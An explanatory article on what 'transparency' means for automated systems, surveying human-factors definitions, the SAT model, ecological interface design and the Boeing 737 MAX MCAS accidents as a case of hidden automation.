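# What transparency means for automated systems: definitions in aviation, process control and machine learning

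## The problem of knowing what an automated system is doing

In the design of automated systems, transparency most commonly means letting people know how a machine comes to do what it does. Engineers apply the word to cockpits, nuclear control rooms, remote-controlled robots and machine-learning models, and their definitions differ about who should know, how much they should know, and whether the knowledge has to match what happens inside the machine. In another established use, the meaning is reversed, and a transparent machine is one so unobtrusive that its user forgets it is there. Much of the disagreement is about whether to measure transparency by what a system conveys about its inner workings to a given user for a given purpose, or to treat it as something a system simply has or lacks.

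### Automation, operators and interfaces

Automation is the use of a machine, usually a computer, to carry out a function that a person previously carried out. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) cites this definition from Parasuraman and Riley. It covers both a thermostat and a neural network. In a short history of the term, *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) quotes a widely accepted definition from 1991, which says that automation controls a task "without human intervention". That definition fits most real systems badly, because a person is present and sometimes has to intervene.

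How much the person still does varies widely. Gawron reproduces a ten-step scale that Parasuraman and two colleagues published in 2000. At the lowest step, the computer offers no help. At the fourth it suggests one course of action, at the fifth it carries out the suggestion if the human approves, at the sixth it gives the human a limited time to veto the action, and at the tenth it acts on its own and ignores the human. The same researchers distinguished four kinds of function that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. The level of automation can differ between these functions within a single aircraft.

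The operator is the person who uses, supervises or takes over from the automation, such as a pilot, an air traffic controller or a member of a control-room crew. The interface is the set of screens, lights, sounds and controls through which information and commands pass between the operator and the machine. The inner workings are the goals, inputs, rules or learned computations, internal states and limits that produce what the system does. Operators learn about the inner workings only through training and the interface.

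What there is to know about an automated system depends on the kind of automation. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019), which reports studies with licensed crews at a nuclear plant simulator, distinguishes automation of single components from what it calls agent-oriented automation. Component-level automation includes controllers, which might adjust a valve to keep the water in a tank at a set level, and interlocks, which block an action until some condition holds, such as keeping a pump from starting while its outlet is shut. The agent-oriented case in the studies was software that took control of the plant and worked through operating procedures. An operator can understand most of what matters about a valve controller by knowing whether it is on, what level it is set to hold, and how far open the valve is. There is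 more to know about software that plans or recommends. It may have considered several options and rejected all but one, and an operator cannot find the reasons by inspecting the physical plant.

### Why reliable automation is hard to supervise

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) gave the classic account of why supervising machines goes wrong. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which usually includes watching the automation and taking over when it fails. But laboratory work going back to 1950 had found that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can replace this watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a written log does not help much, since they can copy down a number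 without taking it in.

A good controller can also hide a fault as it develops, which Bainbridge calls camouflage. Suppose the tank has a slow leak and the controller keeps opening the inlet valve to compensate. The level on the screen stays steady until the valve is fully open, and then it falls. The operator now has to step in without preparation. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time.

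The hardest problem Bainbridge raises is how to check the computer's decisions. The plant's owners installed the computer because it decides better or faster than a person, and then they ask a person to check that it is deciding correctly. The operator can't redo the computer's work in real time and can judge only whether a decision looks acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough for the job, it is unclear how far to trust that assessment. Bainbridge concludes that if operators must follow the details, the computer has to decide by methods and at a speed they can follow, even when this is not the most efficient way technically. Someone therefore has to decide whether making the system intelligible is worth any loss of performance.

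*From Here to Autonomy* (2017), a review by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, describes an "automation conundrum" in which operators know less about what is going on, and are less likely to be able to take over when needed, as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable. Part of the explanation is complacency, which in this literature means checking the automation too rarely and missing failures as a result. The survey of earlier work in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that both experts and novices become complacent, and that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems, particularly those that don't explain their behaviour. In one experiment it covers, people caught more failures when the automation failed more often, but still fewer than people doing the task by hand.

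More recent experiments support parts of this picture. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 204 students directed simulated air traffic. For half of them, software highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and the students judged whether a conflict was coming. For the other half, software resolved the conflicts itself by sending one aircraft higher. Both versions missed the same six of thirty conflicts. The two groups eventually fixed about the same number of missed conflicts, but the group with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer. Researchers use the term "lumberjack effect", from the idea that taller trees fall harder, for the general pattern that people perform worse after a failure when the system had been doing more of the work.

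Both versions failed equally often, so this result reflects how much the automation did, not how reliable it was. One failure in five is also far more than operators see in practice. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* discusses operators whose systems fail once in ten million hours of use, and who come to underestimate the chance of an error. A laboratory can't directly reproduce failures that rare, but it can vary how long people wait between tasks. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) asked twelve volunteers to watch a simplified autopilot for about ninety minutes and judge its actions, which came 8 to 92 seconds apart. After longer gaps, the volunteers responded more slowly, and their eyes had moved around the display less beforehand. The slowing was small and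 accuracy did not suffer, which suggests that a minute and a half of idleness dulls people slightly, though hours of it on a real flight may have a larger effect.

Learned models add a difficulty that Bainbridge did not have to consider. She assumed that somebody had written down the rules the computer was following, but nobody writes down the rules a neural network follows. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), also by Endsley, counts the opaqueness of an AI system's limitations among the new ironies. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES, 2025) similarly argues that people often have to make up for the shortcomings of AI with their own knowledge, while the opacity of machine learning tends to hide the biases they would need to correct.

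### Awareness, workload and reliance

Researchers use the term "situation awareness" for a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. A pilot has all three parts when they see the fuel reading, realise that it is low for this stage of the flight and work out that the aircraft will land with almost no reserve. According to slides published by the National Academies, the first loss is in knowing what is happening, because with more automation people look less at the process it is running and so do not notice a failure.

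Mental workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. As van de Merwe and colleagues point out, information about the automation could raise or lower this workload. An extra display adds to what the operator must take in, but it may also spare the operator the effort of guessing what the machine is doing.

Trust is an attitude, the operator's confidence that the automation will do its job, and ideally it matches the automation's actual reliability. Reliance is the operator's resulting behavior. Calibrated reliance means accepting the automation's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* uses the standard terms "misuse" for accepting wrong advice and "disuse" for rejecting correct advice.

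Reducing trust may not cure complacency. In the air traffic experiment, when students' trust rose above their own average, they became more likely to deal with the conflicts that the software had missed. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that rising trust may have reflected a better sense of when the software would err, although an earlier experiment from the same line of work had found that rising trust slowed people down. If the suggestion is right, operators need a way to tell good output from bad, and information about the system's inner workings is an obvious candidate. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe the hope as a possible "free lunch", in which the operator stays able to step in without losing the benefits of the automation.

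### Seeing into and seeing through

In ordinary speech, "transparent" has two meanings. A clean window is transparent because people look through it without noticing the glass, while a charity's accounts are transparent because people can look into them and find out where the money went. Engineers use both meanings, but they lead to opposite designs, since the first requires hiding a system's workings from the user and the second requires showing them.

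Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) compare two meanings of transparency in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a report for the US Department of Energy. Seeing-into transparency means that the operator can observe what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. This is the usual sense in human factors, and its best-known elaboration is the SAT model, a three-level scheme for what an automated agent should show its operator. Seeing-through transparency means that the automation is so unobtrusive that the user seems to act on the task directly. Someone steering a robot arm from another room, for example, wants to feel the object in the gripper without thinking about the motors or the data link. Designers add elements to the interface to achieve seeing-into transparency, but remove them to achieve seeing-through transparency. The choice can have grave consequences,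 as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX, where the flight-control software behind two fatal crashes worked out of the pilots' sight.

Because the two meanings of "transparency" are easily confused, Skraaning and colleagues recommend a separate word, "apparency", for being able to see into a system. They credit the word to Sheridan and Verplank, who introduced it in 1978. "Apparency" has not replaced "transparency", and a specification that requires only "transparent automation" could still mean showing the operator everything or showing nothing.

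Machine learning has added a third sense of transparency, in which a model is transparent if a person can follow its structure without a separate explanation. A short list of if-then rules would usually qualify, but a large neural network would not. This definition does not refer to an operator or interface, so a model could meet it even if its user saw only a final answer.

### A diversion assistant

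A flight-deck assistant that recommends where to land is a convenient test case for all of these definitions. When a flight cannot reach its planned destination, for example because of an engine failure or a sick passenger, the pilots have to choose another airport. Suppose software on a cockpit tablet recommends one based on the weather, the fuel on board and runway data for the airports within reach. The pilots can reject the recommendation. The software might use a formula written by an engineer or a model trained on past diversions, and it could look the same to the pilots either way.

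Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) built such a system in *Beyond Recommendations* and tried versions of it with 32 professional pilots in a simulator. In the version that gives recommendations, a table lists the nearby airports with their runways, weather, flying time and remaining fuel. The software marks up to three of them as recommended, and colours a cell yellow where an airport barely meets a criterion and red where it fails. It ranks the airports by a weighted sum of their scores on each criterion. A score falls steeply when an airport misses the requirement and rises only gently when it exceeds it. The ranking uses no machine learning, but Zhang and colleagues judge that with so many criteria it is hard to tell exactly what caused a given recommendation, much as with a deep neural network.

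In one test scenario, a flight was bound for Hamburg when a power cut closed the airport. The software recommended Hanover, the usual alternate, which had decent weather and good ground connections. But it took no account of traffic, and in the real event on which the scenario was based, Hanover had filled up with other flights diverted from Hamburg. Even if every figure listed for Hanover was correct, the pilot would still lack the most important fact about the recommendation, that it ignored traffic.

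Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system for small aircraft, is related to the assistant but sits much higher on the ten-step scale. It chooses an airport, flies there and lands. EASA's *Emergency Autoland*, a page from the European aviation regulator, lists the factors it weighs in choosing as runway length and width, distance, fuel range, terrain and weather. Its first activation in service came on December 20, 2025, when a King Air with two pilots aboard lost cabin pressure over Colorado. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that both pilots were conscious, put on oxygen masks, and chose to leave the system engaged while they monitored it. Meanwhile, an automated voice on the radio gave the runway and the minutes to landing, so the tower could clear its traffic, but it wrongly gave the reason as "pilot incapacitation".

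Different groups of people want different things from automated systems. Skraaning and colleagues describe a draft standard on transparency from the engineering association IEEE, whose working group lists users, safety certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers and the wider public as separate audiences. Developers belong on the list too, because most methods of explaining machine-learning models were originally meant for them.

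The pilot who receives the Hanover recommendation has a few minutes to find out whether Hanover will do, what speaks against it, and which factors the assistant left out. The developer wants to know why Hanover outscored Berlin, and whether the same quirk in the weights will produce bad advice over Spain. A certifier, who has to approve the assistant before it flies, cares less about any one recommendation than about the whole range of flights it is meant for and the conditions under which its advice stops being good. If the aircraft later runs short of fuel circling over a crowded Hanover, an accident investigator will want a record of what data the software had at the time, which version was running, and what the screen showed. The coloured table might serve the pilot but give the investigator nothing to work from, and a pilot with an engine out could not use the complete log of inputs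 and scores that would suit the investigator.

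## Transparency as making the automation visible to its operator

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, mostly use "transparency" to mean that the operator can see into the automation. A developer or an accident investigator can spend days studying a log, but a pilot has to follow the automation while it runs.

### From poor feedback to visible automation

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) argued that operators lose touch with automated machines because of poor feedback. He disagreed with the many people who, by the late 1980s, blamed industrial accidents on "overautomation". One of his cases is a China Airlines 747 whose outer right engine slowly lost power in 1985. The autopilot corrected for the pull to the right, much as Bainbridge's controller makes up for the leaking tank, until it could correct no further. The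 aircraft then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew regained control.

Norman imagines that the captain had handed the controls to the first officer instead. To the captain, this is just as automatic, because someone else is flying. But a first officer who had to keep turning the wheel further would probably mention it, and the crew would start looking for the cause. Norman also cites a crash that involved no automation. In 1979, the first officer of a commuter aircraft landing on Cape Cod called out that the approach was too low and got no reply, because the captain was incapacitated and possibly dead. The captain rarely replied to anything, so the silence did not seem unusual.

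The thought experiment may make human crews seem better than they are. In a United Airlines simulator study that Norman mentions, captains pretended to become incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground. This supports the claim that automation itself is not the problem, but it also suggests that a human colleague is an unreliable model of good feedback.

In another case, an airliner was leaking fuel from one wing, and the autopilot kept it level by holding the control wheel over to the right. The wheel was in full view of the crew, but nobody noticed it until the flight engineer had questioned an odd fuel reading. When Norman took part in an informal re-run in a NASA simulator, the flight engineer also missed the wheel, despite having read the accident report. Putting a cue somewhere in the cockpit is therefore not enough to make automation visible.

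Norman suggests that designers leave feedback out because the automation works without it. Adding it is difficult because alarms with a single threshold go off too often, and a machine that comments on everything annoys its operator. In 1989, any competent programmer could make an autopilot report that it was correcting more than usual, but nobody knew how to make one detect unforeseen anomalies and report them at a good moment. Norman concluded that moderately intelligent automation was the worst kind, and that designers should make it either simpler or more intelligent. *The Human Side of Automation* argues similarly that partial automation in cars is the dangerous stage on the way to full automation.

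Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, turned the complaint about feedback into two design requirements. Observability means that users can see what the automation is doing and what it will do next, relative to the state of the process it controls. Directability means that they can redirect it smoothly when they see a need to intervene. Users need to know the state of the process to interpret the automation's actions. The crew with the fuel leak would have gained little from knowing that the autopilot was holding the wheel to the right unless they also knew that a balanced aircraft would not need it. Van de Merwe and colleagues summarise the idea by saying that feedback about changes lets operators anticipate what comes next and quickly recognise an abnormal pattern.

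In their 2004 work on trust, Lee and See wrote that an operator's trust in automation can rest on its purpose, its process and its performance. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, illustrate these with an unmanned military vehicle. The vehicle's purpose might be to detect threats along a route. Its process determines whether it only watches an area or identifies threats within some distance, and its performance includes its unreliability on certain terrain. Lee later proposed that the interface show all three, along with their history, in simplified form.

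This goes beyond the running commentary Norman wanted, because it includes standing facts about the system. The diversion assistant could report every step of its search and still leave the pilot unaware that it does not account for traffic. A description of its process would disclose that, and a record of its performance might show that its advice is poor whenever one airport's closure diverts many flights at once. A sensible pilot who knew this would trust the assistant less on the night Hamburg closes. Chen and colleagues regard that as a success, since they want trust to match reliability and do not expect transparency to increase trust.

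### What each definition requires

Researchers have drawn several definitions of transparency from this idea, with different requirements for designers. Endsley's is the shortest. The glossary of the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on the state of research into people working with AI, combines it with wording from Chen and colleagues.

| Definition from | What transparency is | What evidence would show it |
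|---|---|---|
| Skraaning and colleagues | The operator can observe the automation's responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities, inner workings, performance and effects | Each item is on the interface |
| Endsley | The understandability and predictability of the system | Operators understand it and predict it correctly |
| Chen and colleagues | The quality of an interface that lets an operator comprehend an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning | Operators comprehend these four things from the interface |
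| National Academies | Understandability and predictability, including comprehension of the same four things | Operators understand and predict the system, by whatever means |

An inspector could check a screen against the list from Skraaning and colleagues without meeting any operators, which is an advantage in a regulated industry. However, the list has no natural end. The researchers added to it as they found further demands in the literature, and it does not specify how much detail each item needs. They expect that a radical version of the approach would overload operators.

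Endsley's definition makes transparency depend on whether the operator can understand the system and predict what it will do. A thermostat meets the definition with hardly any display, because anyone can predict its behavior. A screen could cover every item on the longer list and still not meet it if pilots could not make sense of the screen. The answer also depends on who the operator is, since an engineer who knows the diversion assistant's scoring formula may predict its choices easily and a newly qualified pilot may not.

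Chen and colleagues defined transparency as a quality of an interface. The National Academies' glossary borrows their definition with one change, making transparency a quality of the system. Under the glossary's wording, a designer could therefore improve transparency by simplifying the automation without changing the screen, which would not count under the original wording.

The same glossary defines explainability separately, as support for understanding the logic, process, factors or reasoning behind a system's actions or recommendations. Separating the two makes some sense. If the diversion assistant always picked the nearest airport with a long enough runway, pilots would soon learn to predict its choices without reading any explanation. An assistant with a more complicated method might explain each choice well and still surprise the crew with the next one. But the two entries overlap,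 because the definition of transparency also includes the agent's reasoning process. Elsewhere the glossary describes "white-box" AI, meaning AI that can explain its behaviour, as a transparent approach. The glossary mentions accuracy only under "AI explainability", where explanations have to be "satisfactory, accurate, and efficient".

### The SAT model, level by level

The definitions give designers little guidance on what to put on the screen. The best-known attempt to provide that guidance is the SAT model, which Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. Its three levels are based on the three parts of situation awareness in Endsley's account, but each level consists of information about the automated agent. The model also draws on Lee's purpose, process and performance, and on a computer science framework that describes software agents in terms of beliefs,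 desires and intentions.

**Level 1** covers what the agent is doing: its current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. The diversion assistant's screen could show a note that Hamburg has closed and the software is looking for an alternative, mark Hanover as its choice and draw a route on the map. Chen and colleagues describe a drone-control interface that draws a possible route as a dashed line and makes the line solid once the operator confirms the plan.

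**Level 2** covers the agent's reasoning and the constraints it takes into account. In one design that Chen and colleagues discuss, a map shows several unmanned vehicles as icons. Vehicles that can reach the target sooner have larger icons, and an icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle suits the mission. The operator can see at a glance why the agent passed over the closest vehicle. For the diversion assistant, Level 2 would be the table of runways, weather and fuel, with its yellow and red cells and perhaps the weight given to each criterion. A pilot who read down the criteria might notice that traffic was missing. But people are bad at noticing what is absent, particularly in a hurry, so a line reading "traffic not considered" would be safer.

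**Level 3** covers what the agent expects to happen, including the chance of success and the uncertainty in its predictions. The assistant might show the landing time at Hanover, the fuel left on arrival and the forecast weather, each with a range. Chen and colleagues recommend ranges and graphics over bare probabilities, which people misread at the extremes. A rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but the odds go from 19:1 to 99:1. They admit that the research on displaying uncertainty is far from clear. The assistant also has no traffic data, so it would work out the landing time at Hanover as if no other aircraft were waiting. A pilot who saw a narrow range around that time would have good reason to believe it and would be misled, however good the graphics were.

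In Endsley's account, the levels of awareness build on one another. Chen and colleagues say their own levels need not, and are "simply different aspects" of transparency. An operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. A pilot with a failed engine might want to know that the assistant proposes Hanover and how much fuel will be left on landing, and leave the weights for later. So even the best-known scheme for increasing transparency allows operators to be shown less when the task demands it. Saghafian, Vatn and colleagues, in *Understanding automation transparency and its adaptive design implications in safety–critical systems*, analysed fourteen empirical papers and found a shift from fixed, high transparency towards transparency that adapts to the people using the system.

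### Where the levels blur

The main conceptual objection to SAT is that designers cannot tell which level a piece of information belongs to. Skraaning and colleagues found that SAT-based interfaces put the same content at different levels, sometimes within a single design. Even interfaces from the laboratory that proposed the model differed from one another. Van de Merwe and colleagues report the same complaint from an earlier review of transparency models.

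The levels overlap in the original report. Chen and colleagues list the agent's "history of past performance" under both Level 2 and Level 3. They put its planning process, at least in rudimentary form, under Level 1 and its reasoning process under Level 2, but they don't say where planning stops and reasoning starts.

Later designs had the same trouble. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review and revision of the model by its supporters, describes the display for a simulated robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. The Level 1 version includes the strongest current influence on the robot's reasoning, which sounds like Level 2. The Level 2 version adds the top "motivator" behind the robot's actions, such as saving time or resources. Uncertainty was part of Level 3 in one experiment with a planning agent but a separate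 step after Level 3 in a follow-up, so two screens could both have "all three levels" when only one of them showed how sure the agent was.

The diversion assistant's table would be hard to assign to a single level too. Fuel remaining on arrival is a prediction, which suggests Level 3, but the software also uses it to rank the airports, which suggests Level 2. If the same label covers different displays, experiments on "Level 2" may not be testing the same thing, and their mixed results become hard to interpret.

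SAT's defenders have a fair reply to part of this. The same fact may answer two questions, as when a record of past performance explains why an agent chose a plan and also helps an operator guess whether the plan will work. A robot that carries supplies and software that plans routes will also have different things to report, so no scheme could specify in advance what both should display. The 2018 review still calls the original levels independent, but its revised version, Dynamic SAT, links goals, reasoning and projections in loops, which would make some overlap unavoidable. A new plan changes which constraints matter and what the agent predicts, and a failed prediction makes the agent plan again.

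The reply works if SAT is a checklist for telling the operator what the agent is doing, why, and with what expected result, but not if SAT is a scale. Zou and Borst (2025), who study the management of drone traffic in *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency*, follow an earlier argument that Level 3 is a type of information and not a higher degree of transparency. Chen and colleagues had largely conceded this at the start by saying that the levels were not cumulative. But numbering the levels still encourages people to read them as a scale, and a customer who orders a "Level 3" interface has not yet specified what it should show.

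Zou and Borst also argue that SAT does not explicitly cover how automation makes decisions internally, which users may want to know when it fails or does something odd. This criticism is a little strong, since Level 2 includes a "reasoning process". In the examples from Chen and colleagues, however, the reasoning consists of the constraints and trade-offs behind one plan. A pilot who learned that the software chose Hanover for its weather and ground connections would still not know how it had searched for candidates, or whether it had discarded a better airport early on.

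### Information in both directions

SAT in its original form concerns what the automation conveys to the person. Lyons's 2013 model of human-robot transparency also includes information in the other direction. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe the model as having robot-to-human factors, which are what the person needs to know about the robot, and robot-of-human factors, which are what the robot understands about the person. The robot-to-human factors cover the robot's purpose, its tasks, how it makes decisions and what it perceives of its surroundings. One research team used the model to design a display for a self-driving car that showed when the automated mode was available, what the car was doing and why, and what the car had detected around it.

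Robot-of-human transparency is less familiar, but Autoland's mistaken radio message about pilot incapacitation suggests why it could matter. Pilots might reasonably want to see what such a system assumes about them so that they can correct it. Lyons's model also has a team dimension, in which the robot makes clear which tasks are its own, which belong to the person, and which need both. Without this, a crew using the diversion assistant could think the software was checking traffic at Hanover when it had left that task to them.

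Dynamic SAT uses this idea of two-way exchange. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* gives the example of an agent that reports planning around three constraints. The operator knows from an intelligence report, which the agent lacks, that one constraint no longer matters, and tells the agent to drop it. Similarly, a pilot who had heard on the radio that Hanover was full could enter this and have the assistant rank the airports again. The exchange depends on the agent first disclosing its constraints.

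The Coactive System Model of Johnson and colleagues includes a related scheme with three parts: observability, predictability and directability. Engineers use the scheme often enough that *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023) lists an abbreviation for it, OPD. Christoffersen and Woods had counted knowing what the automation will do next as part of observability. The newer scheme makes predictability a separate requirement, which is sensible because an operator may see everything a machine is doing now without knowing what it will do in a minute.

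Directability is an odd thing to include in a theory of transparency because it is a power to act, not a piece of information. The National Academies define it separately, as the ability to influence others' behaviour and to be influenced by them. But Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that lists it as a feature of transparent automation, along with "broadening", which lets operators compare several solutions by asking "what if". One reason to keep the two ideas separate is that a machine could show its operator everything and accept no commands, and it would be odd to call such a machine opaque. However, people also learn how a system works by changing something and watching the result. A pilot who lowers the weight on ground connections and sees Hanover drop to third place learns that its rank depends on that weight, which a static table may not show.

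### Showing the airspace or the plant instead

Ecological interface design, which Vicente and Rasmussen set out in 1992, starts from the work to be done rather than the automation's reasoning. Designers first analyse the plant or airspace at several levels, from its overall purpose down to its physical parts. They then look for a way to show operators its constraints directly. These constraints are the physical laws and operating limits that apply whether a person or the automation is in control.

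In the leaking tank example, the tank's purpose is to hold water at a set level, and its physical parts are valves, pipes and a pump. The purpose and the parts are linked by a simple law, which is that the level changes according to the difference between inflow and outflow. A conventional screen shows only the level, so the operator may not notice the leak while the controller compensates for it. An ecological screen might show the inflow and outflow beside the level. If more water is going in than coming out and the level is not rising, water is escaping somewhere. The operator can see this long before the valve is fully open, without knowing how the controller works.

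Aviation researchers have used the same approach. Zou and Borst compare two ways of showing how long a drone can stay in the air, a battery symbol and an ellipse on the map around all the places the drone can still reach. The ellipse is more useful to someone judging a route, because the drone cannot complete a path that leaves it. In a European air traffic control project, a similar diagram showed controllers which combinations of speed and heading would keep an aircraft clear of the others, so they could judge whether the software's solution was safe and how much room for error it left.

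Under SAT, the operator learns the agent's goals, reasons and predictions, whereas an ecological display shows the world in which both of them have to act, so the operator can check the agent's proposal against it. Zou and Borst call this "domain transparency". It partly solves Bainbridge's problem of how to check the computer's decisions, because the operator only has to see whether the answer fits within the limits, without repeating the computer's calculation or following its reasoning.

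An ecological display could also show what the automation has missed. For diversions, it would show the airports within range and rule out those with short runways or bad weather. If its designers had included airport capacity among the constraints, the pilot would also see Hanover filling up. A display of the recommending software's reasoning could not show this, because that software takes no account of traffic. The ecological display helps only if its designers identify the relevant constraints, and designers who left traffic out of the software may well leave it out of the display too.

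An ecological display on its own shows little about the automation. If Hanover and Berlin both lie within the limits, the pilot can't tell from the map why the software recommends Hanover, or whether its recommendation will change in five minutes. Norman's silent autopilot also failed to convey this information, which anyone working alongside the automation needs. Chen and colleagues address this by treating ecological design as one good way to present the information that SAT calls for. In several studies they cite, designers used it to portray the capabilities and limits of the agent itself.

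Berning (2021), in *Ecological Approach to Increase Agent Transparency in Semi-Automated Air Traffic Control*, objects to starting from the agent because the designer may show too much, and SAT "lacks handles for selecting the right information". A designer who starts from the work can decide whether to include a fact about the agent by checking whether it affects what can happen in the airspace. Berning added the constraints that guided an automated path planner to an existing ecological display for rerouting aircraft. One version began with the planner's goal and then added the physical implications, and the other used the reverse order.

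In a trial with ten participants, fuller versions of the display improved understanding of the planner's decisions. Starting with the goal helped participants more with questions about the planner's strategy, while the reverse order helped them more with predicting why it would make certain decisions. The sample was small, and Berning used only static traffic situations, so participants didn't have to interpret the display while the aircraft kept moving.

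## Transparency as making the automation disappear from view

Engineers who build remote-controlled robots, communication networks and flight controls often call a machine transparent when its user can see through it to the task and doesn't need to look at the machine itself. Displaying the automation's goals and reasons would make such a system less transparent, because it would draw the user's attention away from the task.

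### Acting through the machine

The idea best fits teleoperation, the control of a robot at a distance. An operator freeing a jammed valve on the seabed, for example, mostly needs to know about the valve. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe how designers try to cut the delay between a command and the robot's movement, send back good feedback, and immerse the operator in the remote scene. If the designers succeed, the operator has a sense of being there, known as presence, and is more aware of the remote surroundings. Seeing-into displays are instead meant to make the operator more aware of the agent.

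Communication networks also hide their automation from users. A phone on a moving train switches from one mast to the next without interrupting the call, and the caller would have no use for a notice about each switch. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which work out how far to move the surfaces on the wings and tail. The pilot can make a turn without thinking about the software. Skraaning and colleagues class fly-by-wire among the control methods that engineers can model completely and that are robust enough to hide from the user.

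This approach can also avoid the problem Bainbridge described, that people are bad at monitoring machines that rarely need intervention. If a machine really needs no supervision, its designers can stop asking anyone to supervise it, and the operator can focus on other tasks.

Electronic stability control in cars is a good example. The system compares where the driver is steering with how the car is turning, and when the two differ it brakes individual wheels to bring the car back into line. A skid develops too quickly to consult the driver, who couldn't brake a single wheel anyway because the car has only one brake pedal. A message explaining the intervention would draw the driver's eyes off the road during the skid. Skraaning and colleagues credit the system with saving thousands of lives a year and see little technical reason to make its workings visible.

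Even here, designers leave some of the automation visible. Many cars flash a small dashboard symbol when the system acts and keep it lit if the system has failed. The flashing is of little use during a skid, but a driver who sees the steady light can slow down and have the system repaired.

### Why Boeing added MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX is the hardest test of this approach. In 2011, under pressure from a more fuel-efficient Airbus, Boeing decided to put larger engines on its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The 737 sits low on the ground, so the engines had to go further forward and higher up. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), this changed how the aircraft flew with its nose high. Extra thrust tended to lift the nose further, which could lead to a stall, where the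 wings lose lift. In one tight test turn, pilots also felt the control column slacken as they pulled it back, but the rules require the force to build up smoothly.

Boeing first considered small metal vanes on the wings, then turned to software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS worked only in manual flight with the wing flaps retracted. It responded when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, was too high. It then moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' account of the first crash, Boeing also added MCAS because it wanted the MAX to handle so much like the previous 737 that pilots would need no simulator training. If MCAS worked, pilots would feel that they were flying a familiar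 aircraft, which is what seeing-through transparency aims for.

The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight. At first, MCAS could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees at a time. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The stabiliser could move only 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction, so two uncorrected activations were enough to move it all the way. Pilots could move it back with an electric trim switch, but using the switch also reset MCAS. If the sensor still gave a high reading five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

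In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The following June, another engineer wrote that MCAS would shut down immediately if the reading was faulty, but it did not do so in either crash.

### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on October 29, 2018, with 189 people aboard and a left sensor that read about 21 degrees higher than the right one. As the nose lifted, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall, and it kept shaking for most of the flight. Alerts showed that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. MCAS was not yet active because the flaps were still out.

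When the crew retracted the flaps, the stabiliser moved nose-down for about ten seconds. They extended the flaps again, and after they later retracted them, MCAS activated repeatedly. KNKT reconstructed the remaining six and a half minutes almost second by second. The captain countered each nose-down movement with the trim switch. The first officer, who had at first been unable to find the checklist for unreliable airspeed, read through it while answering air traffic control. But the instruction to switch off the electric trim was in the checklist for a "runaway stabiliser". The captain had a flight attendant fetch an engineer who was travelling as a passenger. Then he handed control to the first officer, who used shorter bursts of trim that did not fully undo each nose-down movement. The force needed on the column rose to 103 pounds, while the rules allow 75 for short periods. About a minute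 after the handover, the aircraft hit the sea.

Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor the night before. They eventually noticed the stabiliser moving, turned off the electric trim with the cutout switches, adjusted the stabiliser by hand and landed safely. This flight is the best evidence for Boeing's view that pilots could manage an MCAS failure without knowing about MCAS. But the crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem, and Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would respond within about three seconds. The crew's report mentioned the disagreeing instruments but not the shaking control column or the cutout switches. Pilots who had read about MCAS might have recognised what had happened and written it down for the next crew.

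KNKT explains why the problem was hard to recognise. A typical runaway stabiliser moves continuously, whereas MCAS stopped when the pilot trimmed and started again five seconds later. Pulling back on the column normally interrupts nose-down electric trim, but Boeing had designed the aircraft so that this did not work while MCAS was active. The noise of the shaking column may also have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel turning. The crew could feel the effects of MCAS but had no way to connect them with their cause.

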